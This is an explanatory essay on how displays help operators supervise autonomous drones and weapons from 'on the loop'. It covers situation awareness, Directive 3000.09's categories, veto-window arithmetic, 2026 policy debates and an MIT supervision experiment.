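# Supervising autonomous systems from on the loop: helping operators understand the situation versus offering them options

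## What a supervisor does and what a display can show

A person who supervises an autonomous system from "on the loop" watches it act by itself and can stop or redirect it in time. Operators do this today with missile batteries and groups of drones. Designers have two broad ways to help them. A display can organise information to help the supervisor understand the situation, or it can let the supervisor choose from plans the machine has worked out.

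Consider a search for a missing hiker. Six small drones fly over a wooded valley, each along its own planned route, and one supervisor watches all six. Drone 4 turns off its route and heads east, although nobody told it to. An understanding display (an interface that organises information without saying what to do) would show patches of mist on the map, the charge left in each battery, the no-fly zone around a hospital and the places where the cameras have detected something. Beside drone 4 it would give the reason for the turn: possible person detected, now following. An options display (an interface that presents two or more machine-generated courses of action) would list three replacement plans:

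- Drone 4 keeps following, and drone 5 covers the abandoned route.
- Drone 3 takes over the following, and drone 4 returns to its route.
- Drones 3 and 4 both follow, and the other four divide up the valley.

The scene is invented, but real systems are similar. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a search system called DroneResponse, whose drones react automatically to bad weather, a low battery or the sight of a person. (Another reaction, steering around no-fly zones, was only a mock-up.) For each reaction, the display gives the event, the action and the reason. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower to improve visibility. The researchers also staged mistakes, and in one recording a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. Suppose that drone 4 has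 made the same mistake.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the work of the person watching the drones supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines it as a human initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Sheridan's *Automation* divides it into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In the valley, the supervisor planned the search and programmed the routes before launch, then monitored the flight until drone 4 turned. Diagnosis comes next, then perhaps intervention. After the flight, the supervisor might learn that these cameras sometimes confuse balls with people.

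An understanding display mostly supports monitoring and diagnosis, while an options display supports intervention based on a diagnosis that somebody or something has already made. All three plans above are based on the assumption that drone 4 has found a person. A supervisor who chooses among them without first checking this has accepted the assumption, perhaps without noticing.

Skipping the diagnosis is tempting because supervisors do not follow every vehicle all the time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an operator who interacts with the computer only intermittently, so the person who must judge drone 4 may have spent the last few minutes looking at drone 1. The US Department of Defense expects this kind of work to become more common as operators of one vehicle become supervisors of several. Cook and Smallman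 (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems about that change and concluded that the displays then in use did not meet even existing needs. Their study reports what experts say the work requires and did not compare displays.

### Four stages of help, and a scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the usual framework for describing where a machine steps into the supervisor's thinking. It divides most tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

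For the six drones, gathering means collecting video, positions and battery readings. Analysis interprets these, for example by producing the label "person" or a forecast that drone 4 will reach the no-fly zone in three minutes. Selecting a decision means working out what the drones should do next, and acting means flying them. The understanding display covers gathering and analysis, and the options display covers decision selection. The drones fly automatically with either display.

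Analysis and decision selection overlap. A forecast that two drones will collide nearly amounts to a recommendation to move one of them. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave detailed information with simple filtering. The other was more graphical and used a search algorithm to narrow the range of solutions. In preliminary results, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display required too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. Because the displays differed in both their graphics and the amount of machine selection, we can't tell which difference led to the complaint about missing detail. Much research on displays has the same problem.

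*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for how much of decision selection a machine does. Researchers still use the scale, which runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine does. Five of the levels in between matter most for the choice of display.

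| Level | What the machine does | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every feasible replacement plan |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The screen lists three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen shows one plan as the best |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The drones adopt the plan when the supervisor accepts it |
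| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time | The drones adopt the plan after a countdown unless the supervisor cancels it |

At level 5 the human is in the loop and the system carries out a plan only if the human approves it, while at level 6 the human is on the loop and the plan goes ahead unless the human rejects it. Engineers call the level 6 arrangement management by exception. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a mode of each kind. Cummings and colleagues report that an operator must approve each launch in the semi-automatic mode, but has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in the automatic mode.

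One system can operate at different levels for different tasks, so stating its level is of little use without naming the task. Drone 4 turned before informing the supervisor, which puts the turn beyond level 6, while the list of three plans for dealing with the turn is at level 3. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The stages and levels are useful for describing what a display does, but experiments are needed to find out whether they predict how well people will perform with it.

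### A menu, a recommendation and an explanation

Studies of "decision support" often treat menus, recommendations and explanations of recommendations as the same thing. A menu gives the supervisor several courses of action to compare. A recommendation is the one course of action that the machine proposes as best, which the supervisor can only accept or reject. An explanation gives the reason for a recommendation, for example that drone 5 should take over the abandoned route because it has the fullest battery.

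Displays often combine different kinds of support. A menu with one plan highlighted is partly a recommendation, and a supervisor in a hurry may treat it only as a recommendation.

An explanation also differs from an understanding display, though the two are easy to confuse because both contain facts about the situation. The facts in an explanation are chosen to support the plan, so a supervisor who reads that drone 5 has the fullest battery learns nothing about whether drone 4 has really found a person. The texts in DroneResponse are different again, because they explain what a drone is already doing and do not advise the human.

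These distinctions limit how far an experiment's results apply to other displays. Even if people follow a single wrong recommendation too readily, they might not do the same with a menu, because a menu might prompt them to compare plans. But comparison helps only if the menu contains a good plan. In the drone search, the right response is to send drone 4 back to its route and ignore the ball, and none of the three plans includes that.

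### Situation awareness and its measurement

Researchers usually say that an understanding display should produce situation awareness. The standard definition, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what will happen to them in the near future. At level 1, a supervisor sees that drone 4 has left its route. At level 2, the supervisor understands that the drone is following something and that nobody is searching its part of the valley. At level 3, the supervisor foresees that the gap in the search will grow and that the drone will soon have to turn back because its battery is low. Comprehension and projection together make up situational understanding.

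One critic has called situation awareness just a label for various mental activities, and others think three levels oversimplify overlapping processes. Most research still uses the definition, and there are two common ways to measure awareness under it.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks questions such as which drone has the lowest battery or which will leave its search area next. Experts with full knowledge of the scenario supply the correct answers. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness on a scale after the trial, which is easier to run and doesn't interrupt the simulation.

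The two do not measure the same thing. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and most of the studies that compared self-ratings with questions found no significant correlation. Self-ratings may reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher whatever it was. The questions have a better record. They picked up a difference that theory predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the technique as designed. (That figure assumes the theory was right about where a difference should appear.)

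Cummings and colleagues point out that freezing a task to ask questions might disturb the work, and that people who expect questions might behave differently. The reviews disagree about this, although one found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked. On balance, better answers to the questions are fair evidence that a display improved awareness. Higher self-ratings alone mainly show that people felt better informed, which could be a problem if they were not.

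Better awareness does not guarantee better decisions. A supervisor can understand exactly what a drone is doing and still choose a poor plan, or choose a good one by luck. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Endsley's finding of 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. That count shows that the link appears in many fields, but not how strong it is. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

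### What it would mean for one display to do better

A display can either help a human on the loop understand the situation or offer them courses of action. Which kind leads to better supervision depends partly on whether "better" means more accurate decisions, faster decisions, less mental workload, or better behaviour when the machine is wrong.

Lower workload and higher awareness do not always bring much better performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that when the machine chose among the options, people had a lower workload and higher awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when human and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice would therefore have seemed more worthwhile to a designer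 who looked only at workload than to one who looked only at performance.

*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. A display meant to help operators understand the situation could therefore lose some of its benefit if it requires a lot of reading. When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried an early version of their explanations on 26 students, 83% of the students could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

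Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept machine advice without weighing the evidence against it, is one possible cause. An experimenter can count cases of over-reliance, but not all of them show bias. If a supervisor studies the video, mistakes the ball for a crouching hiker and lets drone 4 carry on, that is over-reliance without automation bias. A supervisor who never looks at the video shows automation bias even when the drone is right, although the bias does no visible damage then. For someone on the loop, over-reliance often means doing nothing, because the drone keeps chasing the ball until a human stops it.

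Average accuracy can hide all of this. Suppose the machine's advice is correct in 90 cases out of 100. A supervisor who always follows it will also be right 90 times and will catch none of the ten errors. Another supervisor checks the evidence, catches six of the errors and overrules the machine in eight cases where it was correct, making 88 correct decisions (82 plus 6). The supervisor who never checks has the higher score. That may be acceptable if every mistake is equally serious, but probably not if the ten errors include the ones that leave a hiker on the hillside overnight. Experiments are therefore much more informative when they report results separately for cases where the advice was wrong, and also report how often people rejected correct advice.

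## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A supervisor who realises that drone 4 is chasing a ball can correct the mistake only if the drone still accepts commands and there is still time. A human has that power over an autonomous system if the system waits for human approval before acting, or if a human can stop the action before it takes effect.

| Position of the human | Does the system wait for approval? | Can a human stop the action in time? |
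|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval |
| On the loop | No | Yes, by stopping or redirecting the system |
| Out of the loop | No | No |

As with the ten-level scale, the answers can differ from task to task. Suppose each search drone also carries a radio it can drop to a stranded hiker. If the drones choose their own turns but drop a radio only when the supervisor agrees, the supervisor is on the loop for turning and in the loop for dropping the radio. If drone 4 then flies behind a ridge and loses contact, the supervisor is out of the loop for its turns until the drone regains contact. The drone still can't drop its radio, because the supervisor's approval can't reach it.

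The same terms apply to ships and aircraft. If an uncrewed cargo ship changes course by itself to avoid other vessels, an operator on shore with ten minutes' warning and a working satellite link is on the loop. If a fishing boat appears out of the fog and the ship turns before the operator can intervene, the operator is out of the loop for that turn. A pilot using an autopilot to hold a steady altitude is on the loop, because the pilot can disconnect it. An air traffic controller is in the loop if a program suggests a new heading but sends it to the aircraft only after the controller accepts it.

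None of the three positions is always the safest. With a human in the loop, a ship that holds its course until somebody approves a turn will hit a fishing boat in its path if nobody answers. Designers may leave the human out of the loop on purpose, for example in an aircraft that pulls up by itself two seconds before it would hit a hillside, because the pilot may have fainted.

Whether a supervisor can intervene in time also depends on the action. A wrong turn by a search drone wastes a few minutes, and the supervisor can prevent most of the harm even after the turn has begun, but a supervisor cannot correct a warhead's detonation.

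### How the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons

The most widely cited official definitions are American and apply only to weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current definitions come from the January 2023 revision, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the search drones in the valley even if the Pentagon owned them.

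The directive has three main categories:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system that lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

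The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a human may still be able to stop a weapon it calls autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop.

The match is only rough because the Pentagon's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may control when it fires, and may be impossible to recall, as long as an operator chose what it attacks. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon also doesn't require the operator to be on the loop for every shot. Suppose a gun fires at a friendly aircraft and the operator switches it off before the second burst. The gun could still qualify as operator-supervised if the Pentagon considers the damage from one burst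 acceptable, even though the operator was out of the loop for that burst.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people, including senior officials, believe that it requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, reports that the omission was intentional. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point before the 2023 revision.

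Horowitz uses "appropriate judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. A commander can make that decision when authorising a mission, well before the weapon finds anything to attack. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount varies with the weapon's operating environment.

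The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. Its main control is an extra review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. The U.S. Department of Defense also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles. Similar systems that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt too.

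A weapon can therefore skip the senior review if a human is on the loop. But the sudden and massed attacks that the exemption covers leave a supervisor the least time to intervene. The exemption makes more sense if it rests on a judgment that firing at missiles is less risky than firing at people, rather than on confidence in the supervisor's veto.

The directive also requires displays to make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, to show the system's status, and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display supports understanding, though more of the machine than of the battlefield. The requirements neither require nor prohibit offering the operator a choice of courses of action.

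### Five hard cases

With real weapons, a human often makes one decision and the machine makes a later one. The human's position in the table depends on which decision is being considered.

| Case | Position of the human | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | In the loop for the attack, usually out of it after launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition that picks from an approved group | In the loop for the group, often out of it for the individual target | Semi-autonomous |
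| Defence system in automatic mode | On the loop while a veto is possible, otherwise out of it | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if operators can intervene in time |
| Drone that continues alone when jammed | Out of the loop for whatever it does after losing contact | Depends on whether it keeps the target a human chose |
| Approval button pressed without review | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |

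A pilot who selects an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop, because the attack required the pilot's approval, even if nobody can call the missile back. A missile that switches on its seeker only after launch is harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they selected, so its category depends partly on how the crew uses it. Horowitz imagines a missile that goes further and uses computer vision to find a target by itself where communications are impossible. A human would approve the launch but be out of the loop for the choice of target.

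The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of tanks and leave the weapon to strike tanks within it. Selecting every tank of a certain model is not enough, because that is a type of target, not a specific group. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If a drone hits a tank that was never in the formation, no human approved that attack, however the weapon is classified.

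**Automatic mode.** The US Navy's Phalanx gun has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. Horowitz explains that a human normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. After that, the operator is on the loop for a particular burst only if there is time to stop it. The Patriot's automatic mode raises the same problem, because the operator has about 15 seconds to veto.

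A drone that loses its radio link might return home, continue to the target its operator chose or look for a new one. In a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, according to Just Security. A drone that continues to its chosen target is carrying out a human's decision, although nobody can cancel it. Looking for a new target would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the directive. Jamming can therefore move a supervisor from on the loop to out of the loop instantly, leaving the drone to follow a rule that somebody wrote beforehand.

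**An unread approval.** Suppose an operator presses "approve" every time the button lights up, without looking at the target. The operator is in the loop, because the system cannot fire without approval. But the operator is not making the kind of informed decision Horowitz describes, and the system fires at the same targets as it would if it needed no approval. The approval requirement makes a difference only when the operator leaves the room, because the system then stops firing, while one that fires unless vetoed would continue.

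Whether an operator is in the loop or on it depends on policy as well as the weapon's technical abilities. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would put the operator in the loop. A change of policy could put the operator on the loop instead, even with the same drone.

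### How a supervisor runs out of time

A change in the situation can have the same effect as a change in policy. Suppose that a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, heading straight for the ship at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds (30,000 ÷ 300). The ship must fire its own interceptor at least 40 seconds before impact, and it will do so automatically at that moment unless the supervisor objects. The veto window is therefore 60 seconds:

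veto window = distance at detection ÷ speed − latest firing time before impact

A minute may be enough to check the track's speed and course and ask whether any friendly aircraft are nearby. But suppose the radar detects 20 such tracks at once, leaving the supervisor an average of three seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the supervisor can check four tracks, and the ship fires at the other 16 before anyone has time to judge them. The supervisor is still on the loop for four tracks but is out of the loop for 16, even though the machine, its software and its veto button have not changed.

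The supervisor can still press the button to veto any of the 20, but a veto is of little use if the supervisor has had no chance to find out whether the target is a missile or an airliner. A single button to hold all fire would not solve the problem, because it would also stop the ship from defending itself against the real missiles. The time needed for a stop therefore has to include the time needed to decide whether to stop.

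Small changes in the attack can shrink the window quickly.

| Attack | Time from detection to impact | Veto window | Average time per track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missile at 300 m/s, detected at 30 km | 100 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| 20 missiles at 300 m/s, detected at 30 km | 100 s | 60 s | 3 s |
| 1 missile at 600 m/s, detected at 30 km | 50 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 1 missile at 300 m/s, detected at 12 km | 40 s | None | None |
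| 20 missiles at 300 m/s, detected at 45 km | 150 s | 110 s | 5.5 s |

Doubling the missile's speed cuts the window by five-sixths, because the ship still needs the same 40 seconds. For the same reason, detecting the missiles 50% farther away nearly doubles the window. Even then, a supervisor with 20 tracks has only 5.5 seconds for each. These figures also assume that the supervisor starts work at the moment of detection and never hesitates, which most people can't manage.

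With the human in the loop, the operator would have no more time to check tracks, but the ship would not fire at the 16 unchecked ones, and any that were missiles would get through. The choice between in the loop and on the loop is partly a choice between the risk of missing a missile and the risk of firing at something harmless. Firing without a check may be the lesser danger on a ship at war with no civilian aircraft nearby, but probably not near a busy airport.

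The people in charge can also make some decisions before the attack. They might allow automatic fire only at objects that fly low, fast and directly towards the ship, and require approval for everything else. This could reduce the 20 tracks to a number that a supervisor can check, but it works only if nobody has overlooked a harmless object that behaves like a missile.

### Policy in 2026

In 2026 several governments reconsidered how far to move from approving autonomous systems' actions towards supervising them. In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not make it public. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported its contents in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human is in the loop and initiates actions. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions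 while a human monitors them, which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That is close to the definition of being on the loop. Read literally, it would be a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since nobody can correct a missile that is beyond recall. The memorandum does not explain how the two standards fit together.

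In a letter about the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking the wrong people. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore have little evidence with which to judge the answers.

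The 90 days ended on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. It does not mention a new version of the directive, but an article on that subject would not necessarily mention one. If the Pentagon has issued an update, the definitions above may have changed.

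The review could also have to decide what counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as one. The directive's categories fit a missile or drone more easily than a program that proposes courses of action to a commander, who then orders others to carry one out. The commander is formally in the loop, but the program may have done most of the selecting.

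British policy can also be read in more than one way. The 2022 policy requires human involvement suited to the circumstances whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026). In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets.

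Both accounts are understandable, because involvement "suited to the circumstances" need not mean choosing each target, so Britain might be able to relax its practice without rewriting its policy. According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, the government had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans to develop any. Keeping a human on the loop would be consistent with that statement, but removing the human altogether would be hard to reconcile with it.

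The debate continued after a change of government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observed in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October the new government had stepped up its ambitions for military AI. In November, Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticised Britain's targeting plans over human control and the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

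International talks that month did not produce binding rules. Seven countries had proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, and about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party could block the proposal. They agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

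The countries also lack a common definition of the weapons they are discussing. A ban on weapons that act without human control would cover very different systems depending on whether a three-second veto counts as control.

### Should people stop talking about the loop?

Horowitz argues that it may be time to abandon the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons. One reason is that they imply continuous human oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. Nobody supervises an artillery shell after firing it, and few people would call it an autonomous weapon.

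Another complaint is that the terms leave unclear which decision is meant. A commander who authorises a mission and an operator who fires at a particular truck both make decisions about force, and either could be the human "in the loop". When Bloomberg asked for comment on the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That could mean approving every strike or only the mission. Horowitz also thinks the confusion leads officials to hold back weapons that the rules allow, because they believe the rules require a human in the loop.

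Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment and responsibility, which makes it clear that a commander remains accountable for a weapon nobody is watching. These terms are less useful for describing what anyone can do once the weapon is active. In Horowitz's examples, a Phalanx in automatic mode and a missile that finds its own target both involve human judgment. Yet an operator may be able to switch off the Phalanx between bursts, while nobody can overrule the missile after launch.

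The loop terms preserve that difference by specifying who must act for force to be used or stopped. If the operator does nothing, a system with a human in the loop does not attack, while a system with a human on the loop does. An engineer needs to know which kind to build, and an investigator needs to know whether anyone could have prevented a mistaken attack.

Horowitz is right that "a human is in the loop" is too vague to be a policy. A policy could keep the "loop" terms and remove most of the vagueness by naming the action and the conditions. On the ship in the example, the supervisor is on the loop for each interception when the radar detects up to four missiles at once, 30 km away and flying at 300 metres per second. That description is clumsy, but it can be checked against the supervisor's actual performance.

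## What a supervisor needs in order to intervene in time

On the ship under missile attack, a proper check of one track took 15 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to do several different things, and a display that helps with one may do nothing for the others. A successful intervention has four steps, shown here for the drone that is chasing a ball:

1. Notice that something is wrong (drone 4 has left its route).
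2. Diagnose it (the "person" is a ball).
3. Choose a response (send drone 4 back to its route).
4. Act before it is too late (send the command while the battery can still cover the rest of the search).

If any step fails, the intervention fails. For example, a supervisor who notices the drone's turn immediately but wrongly believes it has found the hiker will let it continue.

Supervisors sometimes skip a step and act before they know what is wrong. For example, they can order all six drones to hover, then work out the problem while the drones wait. That is a good reason to give a machine a safe way to pause, but not every machine can have one, because some situations, such as a missile approaching the ship, can't be paused.

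### Why watching makes the early steps harder

Watching a machine work is usually easier than doing the work by hand until the machine makes a mistake. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, collects research on why people who monitor automatic systems are often slow to step in.

One reason is that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to stay alert, but an operator can write down a reading without thinking about what it means. A dependable machine may make the problem worse, because a supervisor who has seen 200 sensible turns has little reason to examine the next one. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that the more reliable the automation is, the more its failures harm performance.

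Operators' skills also fade without practice. Pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls lose some of their ability to fly by hand. The usual remedy is regular practice in a simulator, but a simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of. In the 1980s, the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

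Automation can also hide a fault. A drone with a weakening motor might stay level by running its other motors harder, so the supervisor sees normal flight until the drone suddenly can't compensate.

When supervisors notice a problem, they often have to work out what is happening from scratch. Someone flying drone 4 by hand would know where it had been and why, but a supervisor who has been looking at drone 1 must find out where drone 4 should be, when it left its route, what its camera detected and which drones are close enough to help. Hawley and colleagues report evidence that people in this position are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to make the right correction.

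A supervisor may have a working stop button and time to press it, but have lost track of what the machine is doing. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although it mostly affects people who are on the loop.

The lapses suggest that a supervisor will often be worse at noticing and diagnosing problems than someone who controls the machine directly. This doesn't mean people should go back to manual control, because one person flying six drones by hand would probably crash some of them.

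### Which step is weakest?

To illustrate how the four steps combine with invented numbers, suppose a supervisor has a 0.9 chance of noticing a drone's mistake. A supervisor who notices has a 0.7 chance of diagnosing it correctly, then a 0.9 chance of choosing a good response, then a 0.8 chance of acting in time. The chance of a successful intervention is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.45. The supervisor fails more than half the time, even though each step has at least a 0.7 chance of success.

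| Display | Notice | Diagnose | Choose | Act in time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Understanding display | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Understanding display that is slow to read | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Menu that leaves diagnosis alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Menu that discourages diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

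The menu comes out slightly ahead if it doesn't affect diagnosis. But it loses that lead if the chance of a correct diagnosis falls from 0.70 to below about 0.68, which could easily happen if a few supervisors start comparing plans before they check what the drone has found. The menu would still beat the basic display unless that chance fell to about 0.53.

The better aid depends mostly on which step is weakest. Raising a step's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by 1.29, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the overall chance by only 1.11. An experienced missile crew with ten seconds to spare may understand the threat well but need help acting in time. A search supervisor with blurry video and five minutes to spare probably needs more help with diagnosis.

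None of the displays in the table helps the supervisor notice mistakes. If the supervisor noticed only half of them, the overall chance would be 0.32 with the better display for understanding and 0.33 with the better menu. A good alarm might help more than either.

The calculations leave out cases where a supervisor stops a drone that was doing the right thing. They also assume that the menu always contains a good plan, but the menu for drone 4 had none.

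### Four drones and twelve operators

An experiment at MIT measured something close to these steps. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were Air Force officers or belonged to an officer training corps. The drones flew their routes automatically, so the participants were on the loop for the flying. The researchers built four versions of the screen, and three people used each one.

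| Version | What the screen showed | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and arrival times | The operator |
| Passive | The same facts as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted overloads highlighted and a recommended change to relieve them | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | The drone, unless the operator vetoed the action within up to 30 seconds |

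The manual and passive versions were both meant to help operators understand the situation. The super active version used management by exception and was the only one that put the human on the loop for firing. None of the four gave operators a set of options to choose from. The active version recommended a single change for each overload, although Mitchell and colleagues write that it offered "possible courses of action".

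Each person completed two half-hour sessions with 19 targets. In the slower session, seven events, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, forced a change of plan. The faster session had 13 such events, sometimes two or three within a minute.

In the slower session, scores did not differ significantly between versions. In the faster session, management by exception scored significantly higher than the active version, but not significantly higher than the table or the plain timeline. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for human help. The active version had the lowest performance and awareness and the longest total waiting time.

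Mitchell and colleagues had expected the active version to do better than that. Their explanation is that the highlighting drew people's attention to overloads as much as 15 minutes away, so they tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected what was about to happen. Their main tool was a button that asked for a later deadline for a target. The chance of approval depended on *t*, the number of seconds left before the deadline:

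chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made five minutes ahead had a 49% chance of success, and one made 30 seconds ahead had about 6%. The participants knew that earlier requests were more likely to succeed but didn't know the formula, and they often kept making requests until the last moment while other drones waited. An approved request could also make the drone late for its next targets.

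The researchers conclude that people can be overwhelmed by choices when they plan jointly with a computer. Those choices came from people's freedom to rearrange the schedule, not from a list of plans, so the finding doesn't clearly count against options displays. The highlighting was also a forecast, which helps operators understand the situation more than it helps them choose. If the explanation is right, the active group suffered partly from knowing too much about the distant future. But the highlighting and the recommendations were presented together, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm.

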